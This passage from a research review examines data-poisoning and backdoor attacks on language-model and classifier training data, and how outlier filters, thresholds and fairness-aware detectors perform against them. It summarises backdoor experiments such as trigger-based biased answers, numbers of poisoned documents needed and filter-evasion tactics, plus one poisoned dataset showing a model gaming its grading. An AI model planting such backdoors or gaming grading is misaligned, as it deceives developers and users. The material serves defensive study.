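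Jagielski and colleagues give two reasons why the theorem may not hold in practice. First, a real model may not decide each subgroup separately. In the paper's experiments, some subgroups were hard to attack, and none fell to 0% accuracy even with two poisoned examples for each clean one. Second, the theorem covers only defences without human input. People could label a varied validation set that reveals the attack, but the developer would have to know which subgroups to include.

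Language models can plausibly escape the theorem in the first way, because a model that has learned arithmetic in English can often detect wrong answers to some Welsh problems, even if most of the Welsh examples are poisoned. But in these experiments, models with more trainable weights were generally easier to attack. On film reviews, the worst-hit subgroup lost 20 points of accuracy when only the last layers of a language model were trained, and 51 points when all of them were. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn boundaries more specific to each subgroup, which would bring them closer to the theorem's assumptions.

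### Filters tested against these attacks

They tested TRIM and SEVER on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, using a gender classifier. The table shows how much accuracy the four most damaged subgroups lost when the attacker added two poisoned examples for each clean one. A negative number means the subgroup's accuracy was higher than with no attack.

| Subgroup | No filter | TRIM | SEVER |
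|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 points | −2 | 17 |
| 2 | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| 3 | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 24 | 26 | 18 |

The filters helped on the whole, although Jagielski and colleagues emphasise the failures. Across three poisoning rates and four subgroups at each rate, TRIM reduced the damage in nine of twelve cases, left it unchanged in two and increased it in one. The average damage fell from about 22 points to 9. TRIM almost completely protected the first subgroup even though poison outnumbered its clean examples. This would have been impossible with a locally dependent learner, so the classifier must have used information from outside the subgroup. The test favoured the filters, because the researchers gave them the exact number of poisoned examples. On film reviews, TRIM reduced the damage by about 8% for one model and not at all for the other.

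Two filters designed to detect backdoors, activation clustering and spectral signatures, did worse. Activation clustering groups examples by their hidden activations, and spectral signatures is the projection score of Tran and colleagues. For each clean example in the subgroup, UTKFace had one poisoned example and the film reviews had two.

| Dataset | Filter | Poison found | Training data deleted | Damage before | Damage after |
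|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | Activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 points | 18.8 points |
| UTKFace | Spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 | 29.0 |
| Film reviews | Activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 | 47.7 |
| Film reviews | Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 | 51.7 |

The most informative result is for activation clustering on UTKFace, where the filter deleted about 1,800 photographs to catch all of the roughly 40 poisoned ones. Since no poison was left, the subgroup's remaining 18.8-point loss in accuracy must come from the deletions, apart from random variation between training runs. Accuracy on everyone else fell by only 3.8 points. A likely explanation is that the filter also deleted many of the subgroup's clean photographs because they resembled the poisoned ones, but the published figures do not break the deletions down by subgroup.

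The changes in damage on UTKFace are too small to interpret with confidence, so they don't prove that spectral signatures made the attack worse. If the subgroup has the same share of the test set as of the training data, it has about 35 test photographs, and changes of 3.4 and 6.8 points are about one and two photographs. On the film reviews, spectral signatures found 13.3% of the poison while deleting 15% of the data, no better than deleting examples at random.

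### Poison that moves the reference

A filter can also fail because it estimates what normal data looks like from the poisoned dataset. Steinhardt and colleagues compared two versions of a filter on images of handwritten 1s and 7s. Both combine the L2 and slab defences, which measure distance from a class centre. One version uses the true centres, which poison cannot influence but a real defender would not know. The other estimates them from the dataset, including the poison.

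The attacker added 30 poisoned images for every 100 clean ones. When the filter used the true class centres, the approximate upper bound on test error was 7%, and no attack tried raised the error above 4%. When the filter used centres estimated from the poisoned data, one attack raised the error from 1% to 40%. The poisoned images had shifted the estimated centres and so turned the line between them, which let poisoned images far outside the normal range pass the filter.

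The analysis behind the 40% leaves out any harm from deleting clean images. But as the centre moves towards the poison, it also moves away from the clean images on the opposite side, so a filter with a fixed distance threshold should delete more of them.

Steinhardt and colleagues could still guarantee a low error with estimated centres when the poison was at most 5% of the clean data. An attacker is unlikely to control 30% of a large post-training mix, but can more easily reach that share within one small cluster. Thirty poisoned examples would be a negligible share of 2.25 million demonstrations but a majority in a cluster with 20 clean ones.

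Using a reference that poison can't influence doesn't fully solve the problem either. On film reviews, poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter used the true centres. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the vocabulary of nearly 90,000 words, many of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, which gives poisoned text more ways to look normal. Filtering with an independent reference can also delete more clean data. For example, they describe a defence that accepts only documents whose words are all on a fixed list. It would reject text in a dialect whose words are missing from the list, however common that dialect is in the dataset.

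### Clean examples that weaken the poison

If clean examples near the poison counteract it, deleting them removes a protection. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) measured how many poisoned examples it takes to make a linear classifier fail on various subgroups. A subgroup was much easier to attack when a classifier that misclassifies it had nearly the same loss on clean data as a normal classifier. Clean examples from the subgroup widen this gap because the wrong classifier fails on them, so by this measure, deleting them should make the subgroup easier to attack.

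More direct evidence for language models comes from Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*. They poisoned the Alpaca dataset and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on it. In one attack, the trigger was the subject of Joe Biden, and the poisoned responses described him negatively. In another, the trigger was any request for Python code, and the poisoned responses included a useless extra line. They kept the poison at 0.5% of the training data and varied the number of clean examples on the same subject.

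| Clean examples on the subject, as a share of the training data | Negative answers about Biden | Python answers with the extra line |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.5% | 29.3% |
| 0.25% | 29.0% | 17.1% |
| 0.5% | 21.5% | 14.0% |
| 0.75% | 14.5% | 5.5% |
| 1.0% | 13.0% | 1.2% |

Both attacks steadily weakened as the number of clean examples increased. Alpaca already contains 131 Python examples, about 0.25% of the data, so the second row of the Python column represents the original dataset. The first row appears to be the result of removing those examples, which raised the attack's success rate from 17.1% to 29.3% (from 28 to 48 of 164 test problems). A filter that deleted the same examples but missed the poison should have much the same effect.

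Most filters delete some genuine data and some poisoned data. Yan and colleagues also tested the ChatGPT quality filter that *AlpaGasus* applied to Alpaca, with the same threshold, against seven attacks of 520 poisoned examples each. In the Python attack, the filter cut the poisoned share of the data from 1% to 0.07%, leaving only about six poisoned examples. The same filter had kept about 12% of the code examples in the original Alpaca. If it kept a similar share of the clean code here, it was about ten times as likely to keep a clean code example as a poisoned one, and it weakened the attack despite deleting most of the clean code.

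The filter worked much less well when the poisoned responses praised Biden. By calculation, about 106 of the 520 poisoned examples remained, or 20%, compared with 18% of all other examples, so the poisoned share rose from 1% to 1.14%. The poisoned responses were probably accurate and well written but one-sided. Yan and colleagues report that filtering still reduced the attack's effect, probably because fewer poisoned examples remained.

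Pretraining may provide similar protection. Poison equal to 1% of the data raised the share of negative answers about OpenAI from 6% to 72%, but about abortion only from 10% to 32%. Yan and colleagues suggest that the pretraining data contained far more about abortion, which made the model's existing attitude harder to change. If so, clean post-training examples matter most on rare or recent subjects, where an outlier filter is also likely to delete them.

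### Clean examples that strengthen the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can make a model learn a hidden behaviour. In their main experiment, a model instructed to answer in German wrote lists of numbers, with no German in them, for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, Qwen3-8B, never answered in German when trained on 5,000 of these lists alone. When the training data also included 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the second copy gave German answers to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

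Training for longer on the poison alone did not produce this effect. With the dataset fixed at 30,000 examples, German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and disappeared when all or none were. Three other experiments gave similar results. In one, the poisoned examples used outdated bird names, and the model adopted a 19th-century persona. In another, they showed a model gaming its grading when instructed to, and the researchers gave the same instruction with unrelated questions and counted harmful or hostile answers. The last used a small image classifier trained on digits with a white patch and a wrong label.

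| Poisoned examples | Unwanted behaviour, poison alone | With clean examples of the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Number lists | 0% | 72.0% |
| Old bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gaming the grading | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Mislabelled digits | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The clean data had to resemble the poison without containing its trigger. The German answers disappeared when Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions from Alpaca, and also when they removed the names from every example. The experiments used two small language models and mostly poison that the researchers had made for the purpose. The number-list effect also depended on the training algorithm, so it may not occur in every developer's setup.

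Their explanation is that in the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always occur together. The model can attribute the unwanted trait to either, and training favours the task because it is the more prominent feature. Clean examples of the same task without the trait rule out that explanation, so the model links the trait to the trigger instead. In a simplified regression model, the share of the trait that the trained model shows when it encounters the trigger is

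L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here *n_p* is the number of poisoned examples, *n_c* is the number of clean examples without the trigger, and *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants *a* and *c* represent the model's resistance to change. They have the same effect as *a* examples of the task alone and *c* examples of the trigger alone, none of which show the trait.

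### Which clean examples matter

The two results are compatible because they come from adding different kinds of clean data. Yan and colleagues added examples that contained the trigger and had normal responses, which directly contradict the poison. Clarke and colleagues added examples of the same task without the trigger, which help the model identify the trigger. The regression model can represent both results. A clean example that contains the trigger but not the task has the same effect as increasing c by one, which lowers L.

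The following table shows L for 5,000 poisoned examples, with a = 50, c = 1,500 and q = 1. Clarke and colleagues chose these constants for illustration. The last row extends their model.

| Clean examples of the task, without the trigger | Clean examples with the trigger, without the task | Share of the trait shown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 76% |
| 50,000 | 0 | 75% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 42% |

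Deleting half of the ordinary clean examples barely weakens the attack, because the remaining 50,000 are more than enough to identify the trigger. Clarke and colleagues also cite an experiment by Souly and colleagues (2025), in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor regardless of how much clean data there was. A developer therefore can't expect accidental deletions to provide much protection.

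By contrast, deleting the 5,000 clean examples with the trigger raises the share from 42% to 76%. Deleting 5,000 examples at random from the whole dataset would leave it at about 42%. These figures come from a simplified model, and the attack gains only if the filter also misses most of the poison. An outlier filter is more likely to delete the clean examples with the trigger if the trigger is itself unusual, such as a rare language. Almost no clean examples contain a made-up string such as "cf", so a filter has few to delete, but a subject, a writing style or a dialect can occur in many of them.

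## How defenders set the threshold

Whether a filter deletes such useful clean examples depends largely on its threshold. The anomaly score only ranks examples, so the defender must decide how far down the ranking to delete. Defenders use several rules for this, and each works only under conditions they can rarely check.

### Deleting a set amount

The simplest rule deletes a fixed share of the data, such as the 5% per class that Koh and colleagues use. It requires no knowledge of the attack, but it deletes the same share however little of the data is poisoned. If the filter deletes a share k of the data and the poisoned share is e, its precision cannot exceed e/k, however good the outlier score is. With 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of 100,000, a filter that deletes 5% removes at least 4,900 clean examples.

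Tran and colleagues delete from each label 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples they expect there. The extra half allows for clean examples that score higher than some poisoned ones. In their main tests, the attacker planted 250 or 500 images under one label, and the filter left ten or fewer of them in 14 of 16 cases. It left 24 and 57 in the other two, where the backdoor had worked least well before filtering, presumably because a weakly learned trigger stands out less in the network's activations.

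Deleting clean images did no visible harm in these tests. With a bound of 500, the filter deletes 7,500 of 50,500 images, at least 7,000 of them clean. Accuracy on ordinary images still stayed between 92.2% and 93.0%, compared with 92.7% for a network trained on clean data. However, CIFAR-10 has thousands of similar images per class, and the tests measured only overall accuracy.

The rule depends on the defender's estimate of how many images are poisoned. If the defender expects 250 poisoned images and the attacker plants 1,000 under one label, the filter deletes 375 images from that label and leaves at least 625 poisoned ones. If the estimate is too high, the filter deletes more clean data under every label.

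A defender also has to know which end of the ranking to delete. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) builds on the observation that models usually learn poisoned examples more easily than clean ones, so after training most low-loss examples are poisoned. Some clean examples have equally low losses, so no fixed threshold separates the two exactly. The method therefore trains a deliberately backdoored model on the low-loss examples and uses it as a reference to find the rest of the poison. Deleting from the low end would mostly spare examples of rare skills. It would put the easiest, most repetitive clean examples at risk, but removing those does less harm.

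### Cutting at a gap in the scores

Some filters derive the threshold from the shape of the score distribution. GradSentry, the gradient filter from Zhao and colleagues, smooths the scores of all N examples into a curve:

ĝ(x) = (1/Nh) · Σᵢ K((x − H̄ᵢ)/h), with h = 1.06 · σ̂ · N^(−1/5)

H̄ᵢ is the score of example i, K is a bell curve, σ̂ is the standard deviation of the scores, and h sets the amount of smoothing. The filter finds the peak nearest 0 and the peak nearest 1, and places the threshold at the lowest point between them. If it finds no clear pair of peaks, it sets the threshold to 0.7.

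This rule needs no estimate of how much poison there is, but it works only if the poison forms its own peak and nothing else does. Zhao and colleagues report 100% recall at every poisoned share they tested, from 1% to 90%. At shares of 5% or less, the average F1 was 82.4%, which implies a precision of roughly 70%. They did not test shares below 1%. A hundred poisoned examples among 100,000 would make a very small bump in the curve, and a few hundred high-scoring clean examples could hide it.

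Clean data can also create the second peak. The curve for the invented three-group dataset from earlier has no second peak. But if the losses of the 4,900 rare valid examples, which centre on 2.0, had a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.4, they would form a small one. The lowest point between the two peaks would then be at about 1.8, and the filter would delete more than four-fifths of the rare examples. The poison would have almost no effect on the threshold.

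Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how the filter works. This attacker added ordinary sentences to the prompts and kept part of the correct answer in the response, so that the poisoned examples would produce more normal gradients. Recall was still 100% in all eight tests. An attacker might do better by planting decoys with intermediate scores to fill the gap.

### Tuning on trusted data

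A defender with a small trusted validation set can train a model at each of several thresholds and keep the threshold whose model scores best on that set. This handles ordinary bad data well but can fail against backdoors, which ordinary validation questions do not trigger. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, the loss filter lowered validation accuracy by 3.0%, so a defender who tuned on accuracy would have chosen not to filter. The defender could plant a practice backdoor and pick the threshold that catches it, but this tunes the filter to an attack the defender thought of.

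Another option is to limit the false-positive rate directly. The defender scores a reference set of n examples known to be clean, and sets the threshold so that only a share α of them exceed it. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, express this as a p-value for each new example with score s:

p = (1 + number of reference examples with scores of at least s) / (n + 1)

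A low p-value means that few clean examples look as unusual as the one being tested. If a new clean example comes from the same distribution as the reference set, the probability that its p-value is α or less is at most α, whatever the score measures. A filter that flags every example with p ≤ 0.01 therefore has an average false-positive rate of at most 1%.

That average is over all the reference sets the defender might have drawn, and the true rate for one particular set can be higher. If the scores have no ties, the true rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. This gives about a 5% chance that the true rate exceeds 15% with 100 reference examples and a limit of 10%, and about a 3% chance that it exceeds 1.5% with 1,600 examples and a limit of 1%. The relative spread shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nα), so a limit of 0.1% needs ten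 times as many reference examples as a limit of 1% to be equally reliable.

The limit also applies only to the reference mix as a whole, so the rate within a subgroup can be much higher. If the data to be filtered contains more of a minority dialect than the reference set, or a language that the reference set lacks, the limit no longer holds.

### When the reference set is not clean

Few post-training developers have a reference set that they know to be clean. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) shows that outliers in the reference set usually make the filter too cautious. Suppose a reference set of 1,000 examples contains 50 poisoned ones that outscore all the clean ones, and the defender limits false positives to 2%. The threshold then falls among the poisoned examples, so the filter flags no clean examples but catches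 only about 40% of similar poison.

The error goes the other way if the outliers have lower scores than the clean examples. If half of the reference set is planted examples with very low scores, a 1% limit on the whole set lets the filter flag 2% of the clean examples. Bashari and colleagues consider this possible in adversarial settings but less common in practice. Poisoning is an adversarial setting, though, and an attacker who can write ordinary-looking examples could try it.

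Cleaning the reference set with the same filter raises the false-positive rate. Suppose all 1,000 reference examples are clean, and the defender removes the 20 highest-scoring ones as a precaution, then sets a limit of 1% on the remaining 980. The true false-positive rate works out to about 2.9%, because the threshold was set without the most unusual clean examples, which often contain rare skills and dialects. Bashari and colleagues found that such trimming raised the false-positive rate far above its limit on one dataset. They recommend having people check the highest-scoring reference examples, perhaps 50 of them, and removing only the confirmed outliers. This works for fraud records, where an investigator can settle each case, but someone checking post-training data may find nothing wrong with a poisoned example whose answer is correct.

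### Limiting the share of mistakes among deletions

A defender may care more about precision than about the false-positive rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Bates and colleagues apply to these p-values, limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged examples that are clean.

1. Compute a p-value for each of the m examples and sort them from lowest to highest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th lowest p-value is at most kα/m.
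3. Flag the k examples with the lowest p-values, or none if there is no such k.

With α = 10%, at least 90% of the flagged examples should be poisoned on average. If the data contains no poison, any deletion is a mistake, so the guarantee means the filter deletes nothing at least 90% of the time. The filters that Zhao and colleagues tested deleted some clean data from every dataset.

The procedure needs a large reference set and a score that separates poisoned examples from clean ones very well. To flag 100 examples out of 100,000 at α = 10%, the 100th lowest p-value must be at most 0.0001. The lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the defender needs at least 9,999 clean reference examples, and with exactly that many, the flagged examples must outscore every one of them. In the three-group dataset, a typical poisoned example has a loss of 2.2, and about 1.5% of the clean examples have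 higher losses. The procedure would almost always flag nothing, which is correct because no threshold on that score can reach 90% precision.

Bates and colleagues define an outlier as an example that does not come from the reference distribution, and their guarantee applies only under this definition. It therefore does not protect clean data of a kind that the reference set lacks. If a developer adds a new source of Yoruba demonstrations and the reference set has none, any that the procedure flags count as correct detections.

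The guarantee again holds on average over possible reference sets. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of defenders, such as 90%. With 1,000 reference examples, the adjustment raises the lowest possible p-value from about 0.001 to about 0.0046, so the filter catches fewer outliers.

A defender might instead test whether the dataset contains any outliers, and filter only if it does. Fisher's combination test, a standard way to combine p-values into one result, gives too many false alarms here because every p-value depends on the same reference set. If the dataset is three times the size of the reference set, the false alarm rate rises from the intended 5% to about 20%. Bates and colleagues provide a corrected version, but a harmless new data source could also trigger it.

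### The cost rule

All these rules limit one kind of mistake without asking how much each kind costs. Standard decision theory does ask, and the derivation is short. Suppose a share e of the dataset is poisoned. Let p₁(s) be the density of score s among the poisoned examples and p₀(s) its density among the clean ones. By Bayes' rule, an example with score s is poisoned with probability

P(poisoned | s) = e·p₁(s) / (e·p₁(s) + (1 − e)·p₀(s))

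Let Cc be the cost of losing a clean example and Cp the cost of keeping a poisoned one. Keeping the example costs Cp · P(poisoned | s) on average, and deleting it costs Cc · P(clean | s). Deletion is the better choice when the first of these is larger. The two probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels, so the defender should delete the example when

p₁(s) / p₀(s) > (1 − e)·Cc / (e·Cp)

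The left side is the evidence from the score, and the right side is how strong that evidence has to be. If one example in a thousand is poisoned and keeping it does 100 times as much harm as losing a clean one, the right side is about 10. The filter should delete only examples whose scores are at least ten times as common among poisoned examples as clean ones. If the ratio on the left rises with the score, the rule amounts to a single score threshold.

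### Why defenders cannot fill in the numbers

The attacker chooses e and has every reason to hide it. One way to estimate it uses the p-values. Those of clean examples spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of poisoned examples cluster near 0, so the number of high p-values indicates how much of the data is clean. Bates and colleagues use such an estimate, which comes from Storey:

clean share ≈ (1 + number of p-values above λ) / (m(1 − λ))

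With 100,000 examples and λ = 0.5, chance alone moves this estimate by about 0.3 percentage points, even with a perfect reference set, so a poisoned share of 0.1% is too small to detect.

Cp is harder still, because it depends on what the attacker wants. An invitation to click on a link is a nuisance in a recipe assistant but a serious problem in a bank's assistant. Cp also depends on what else is in the dataset. Keeping one more poisoned example changes nothing if the attacker has planted far more than the attack needs, but it could matter a great deal if the attack is just short of working. Clarke and colleagues, whose poison had little effect without clean data, describe this dependence as a potential limitation of methods that audit or filter examples in isolation. The cost rule shares this limitation because it judges each example separately.

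Cc varies across the dataset, because an example of a rare skill is harder to replace than one of many near-copies, and each further deletion from the same skill does more harm than the last. A single threshold treats all these losses as equal, which is the argument for separate thresholds for subgroups. Defenders who lack the numbers for the cost rule can still use it to work backwards from a threshold to the costs that would justify it.

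### The base rate

Measured false-positive rates give a rough idea of how much precision falls when poison is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, and a filter catches all of them with the same false-positive rates that GradSentry had on clean data.

| False-positive rate | Where it comes from | Clean examples deleted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | FreebaseQA | about 60 | 63% |
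| 2.83% | Average of four datasets | about 2,827 | 3.4% |
| 10.64% | WebQA | about 10,600 | 0.9% |

At the average false-positive rate, the filter deletes 28 clean examples for every poisoned one. It would need a rate of 0.1% or less to delete no more clean examples than poisoned ones. GradSentry achieved that rate on two of the four question-answering datasets, which are much more uniform than a post-training mix.

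### Raising the threshold

The obvious response is to raise the threshold, and the three-group dataset illustrates the drawback. The last column of the table applies the cost rule in reverse, giving the number of clean examples that removing one poisoned example would have to be worth for each threshold to be the best choice.

| Threshold (loss) | Rare valid examples deleted, of 4,900 | Poisoned examples caught, of 100 | Cp/Cc at which the threshold is best |
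|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2,450 | 69 | 61 |
| 2.4 | 777 | 31 | 34 |
| 2.6 | 327 | 16 | 26 |
| 3.0 | 30 | 2 | 16 |

Raising the threshold from 2.0 to 2.6 keeps 2,123 more rare examples, but the filter then misses 84 of the 100 poisoned examples. Precision rises only from 2.7% to 4.6%. A defender would choose 2.0 if keeping a poisoned example is 61 times as bad as losing a clean one, and 2.6 if it is 26 times as bad. No defender can estimate the ratio that closely, yet the choice determines whether the filter removes half of the rare examples or 7% of them.

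### How many poisoned examples an attack needs

The value of catching some of the poison depends on how many examples the attack needs. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured that number in pretraining in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text, up to about 260 billion tokens. The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, but it did not work with 100.

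The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and varied the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Attack success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. Each dataset contained as many harmful requests with refusals as poisoned examples, so the model always had examples of how to respond without the trigger.

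If the number of poisoned examples stays constant, they make up a smaller share of a larger dataset, so a filter with the same recall and false-positive rate has lower precision. If 250 poisoned examples were added to the 2.25 million demonstrations in the larger Olmo 3 reasoning mix, a filter with full recall and a 2.83% false-positive rate would delete about 64,000 clean examples, and its precision would be 0.4%.

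How a larger dataset changes the best threshold depends on how much each clean example is still worth. If the dataset grows tenfold and the amount of poison stays the same, the poisoned share falls to about a tenth of what it was, which makes the right side of the cost rule ten times larger and calls for a higher threshold. But if each clean example is then worth only a tenth as much, because there are so many others like it, the two effects cancel and the threshold can stay where it is. That is plausible for common requests. If a skill still has only 200 examples after the rest of the dataset grows, those examples keep their value, so the threshold should rise for rare subgroups.

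Other experiments disagree about how widely the constant number applies. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of hidden tool-use behaviours planted by fine-tuning, also found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, but its attack needed several times as many as 250. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), the success of a different kind of fine-tuning attack depended on the share of poisoned data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) includes a pretraining experiment, with one training run per setting, in which a more complex behaviour barely took hold even with tens of thousands of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours and left open whether complex ones need more data.

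Deleting clean examples at random does not help the attacker if an attack's success depends only on the number of poisoned examples. But if it depends on their share of the data, a filter that misses the poison and deletes half of the clean data helps the attacker by roughly doubling that share. GraCeFul deleted nearly half of the examples in clean WebQA.

### What partial recall is worth

Suppose an attack needs at least N* poisoned examples to work and the attacker plants N. A filter with recall r leaves (1 − r)N of them, so it stops the attack only if

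r > 1 − N*/N

In the pretraining experiment, the attack worked with 250 documents and failed with 100. If the attacker plants 250, a filter with 60% recall would leave 100, which should be few enough to stop the attack. A recall of 16%, as with the threshold of 2.6, would leave 210 and might well achieve nothing. If the attacker plants 1,000 to be safe, the filter needs 90% recall to get down to 100. Adding the extra examples is easier for the attacker than lowering the threshold is for the defender, since even 1,000 examples are a tiny share of a large dataset.

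Real attacks do not always have such a sharp minimum. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, removing half of the poison cut the attack's success rate by more than half. In Clarke and colleagues' bird-name experiment, a second small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, was trained on 600 poisoned examples in a much larger clean set. It then adopted the 19th-century persona in 77.3% of its answers to prompts with the trigger. With 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of the same size, it did so in 7.7%. Filtering out five-sixths of that poison would have been nearly as good as filtering out all of it.

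Partial recall is therefore useful if it brings the number of poisoned examples near or below what the attack needs. A cautious threshold that catches a sixth of the poison gives little protection relative to the clean data it deletes. A defender who can't tolerate a more aggressive threshold might do better to delete nothing and look for backdoors in the trained model.

### Official guidance

Government advice recommends looking for outliers. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and international partners published guidance on protecting the data that AI systems use. CISA (2025) urged federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, among others, to adopt it. The FBI's *AI Data Security* (2025) lists the data supply chain as a risk from the planning stage onwards.

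The joint guidance from the NSA, CISA, FBI and international partners proposes data sanitization and anomaly detection to identify suspicious training data, according to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). JD Supra's *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance* adds that organisations should isolate and audit suspicious data where feasible, which is less drastic than deleting it. Organisations that follow this advice still have to choose a threshold. If one example in a thousand were poisoned and the filter had GradSentry's average false-positive rate, auditors would read about 28 clean examples for every poisoned one.

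## Filtering within subgroups, and repairing or reviewing instead of deleting

Filtering with a single threshold compares every example with the whole dataset, which puts rare subgroups at a disadvantage. One remedy is to compare each example with its own subgroup. Fairness researchers have studied this for detectors that flag people, such as suspected fraudsters, so most of their tests use tables of personal records. Instead of deleting a suspect example, the developer can also rewrite it, give it less weight, have someone read it, or mark it.

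### Flagging every group at the same rate

*FairOD* (Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu, 2021) shows with simulated data that a group's size alone can raise its members' outlier scores. As one group shrank relative to the other, its members' scores rose and the detector flagged a larger share of them.

They consider two definitions of a fair detector. Let O = 1 mean that the detector flags an example, Y = 1 that the example is a true outlier, and a and b two groups. Statistical parity requires equal flag rates:

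P(O = 1 | a) = P(O = 1 | b)

When poison is scarce, a group's flag rate is almost the same as its false-positive rate, so parity protects clean examples in every group about equally. But a filter that deletes examples at random also satisfies it. Group fidelity therefore requires equal recall:

P(O = 1 | Y = 1, a) = P(O = 1 | Y = 1, b)

Nobody can check this without knowing the true outliers, so Shekhar and colleagues instead require the new detector to rank the members of each group in the same order as the original did.

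Statistical parity can conflict with removing poison. If an attacker hides all the poison among Welsh examples, a perfect filter flags only Welsh examples and violates parity. A filter that satisfies parity must either delete clean English examples or miss Welsh poison.

The simplest way to equalise flagging rates across groups is to rank each group separately and flag the same share of each. Shekhar and colleagues reject this because the detector would need each person's group label when it makes a decision, which is unlawful in settings such as employment. The objection is probably weaker for training data, where the filter scores texts rather than people. Shekhar and colleagues' detector, FairOD, uses group labels only in training. It learns to compress and reconstruct each record, and the reconstruction error is the outlier score. Training penalises correlation between scores and groups,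 and departures from the original ranking within each group.

Their test closest to post-training text used 3,982 tweets, a fifth of them in African American dialect. Abusive tweets, 5% of each group, counted as the outliers. An ordinary detector flagged 10.2% of the dialect tweets and 3.7% of the others, while FairOD flagged 5.3% and 4.9%. However, both detectors were poor at finding abuse, ranking an abusive tweet above a non-abusive one only 55% to 57% of the time, where chance is 50%, so there was little accuracy to lose by evening out the flag rates.

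Equal flag rates were also harder to reach on other data. Among credit-card customers, the ordinary detector flagged 6.4% of those aged 25 or under and 4.5% of the rest, while FairOD flagged 6.6% and 4.7%. A simpler remedy, giving minority records more weight while the detector trains, brought the rates for tweets to 5.7% and 4.8%. On one simulated dataset, though, it widened the gap, moving the rates from 8% and 4% to 20% and 2%.

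P and Abraham (2020), in *Fair Outlier Detection*, measure how much a detector has to change to become fairer. (The first author's surname is a single letter.) Their method, FairLOF, modifies the local outlier factor, a popular score that compares the density of the data around an example with the density around its neighbours. A member of a small group often has neighbours from other groups, which tend to be farther away, so it looks isolated. FairLOF shortens the distances for such examples. If the distance measure instead places a small group in one tight cluster, the detector flags too few of its members, and FairLOF lengthens the distances.

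The FairLOF experiments had no labelled outliers, so they measured quality by agreement with the original detector. On census records of 48,842 people, each detector flagged 500. One setting of FairLOF replaced only about 28 of the original 500, yet reduced the mismatch between the make-up of the flagged set and that of the dataset by 34%. A second setting replaced about 56 and reduced it by 40%. The replacements had nearly the same original scores as the records they displaced, so little quality was lost by the original detector's standard. In a dataset of 649 students, the mismatch fell by only 17% at either setting.

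### Looking for poison inside each subgroup

Comparing examples within subgroups can also help to find poisoned data. *Towards Fair Classification Against Poisoning Attacks* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduces F-Attack, whose poisoned records lie close to the centre of their labelled class but look unusual in their subgroup. For example, a record might resemble high earners in general but not women with high incomes. The paper also proposes a defence called Robust Fair Classification (RFC).

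1. Split the data by class and subgroup, for instance into women and men with high and low incomes. In each part, score every record by its projection on the top singular vector of the centred records, as in the spectral-signature filter but without squaring.
2. The poison could be at either end of that direction, so propose two sets for deletion, roughly the most extreme tenth of the part at each end.
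3. For each proposed set, train a classifier on all the other data.
4. Rate each classifier on a clean validation set. The rating is its accuracy minus three times the amount by which its unfairness exceeds a tolerance, summed over the groups.
5. Delete the set whose removal gave the highest rating, then repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

Xu and colleagues intend the validation step to keep the algorithm from removing too many clean records. But the algorithm as published deletes the best-rated set in every round, even if the classifier did better before the deletion, so it would keep deleting records from clean data. Adding "delete nothing" to the options in step 5 would fix this.

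They tested RFC on census data with linear classifiers. The table shows accuracy and, in brackets, the gap in percentage points between the shares of high-earning women and high-earning men that the classifier identified. The attacks used 15 poisoned records for every 100 clean ones. SEVER is the gradient filter that Jagielski and colleagues also tested.

| Training data | No filter | SEVER | RFC |
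|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 81.7% (3.7) | 81.2% (4.0) | 81.1% (4.1) |
| F-Attack, poison recorded as women | 68.6% (4.7) | 76.5% (4.8) | 80.0% (3.7) |
| F-Attack, poison recorded as men | 77.5% (22.1) | 75.5% (9.1) | 79.5% (5.3) |
| F-Attack, adapted to evade RFC | 78.8% (24.0) | 76.5% (7.3) | 80.2% (5.5) |

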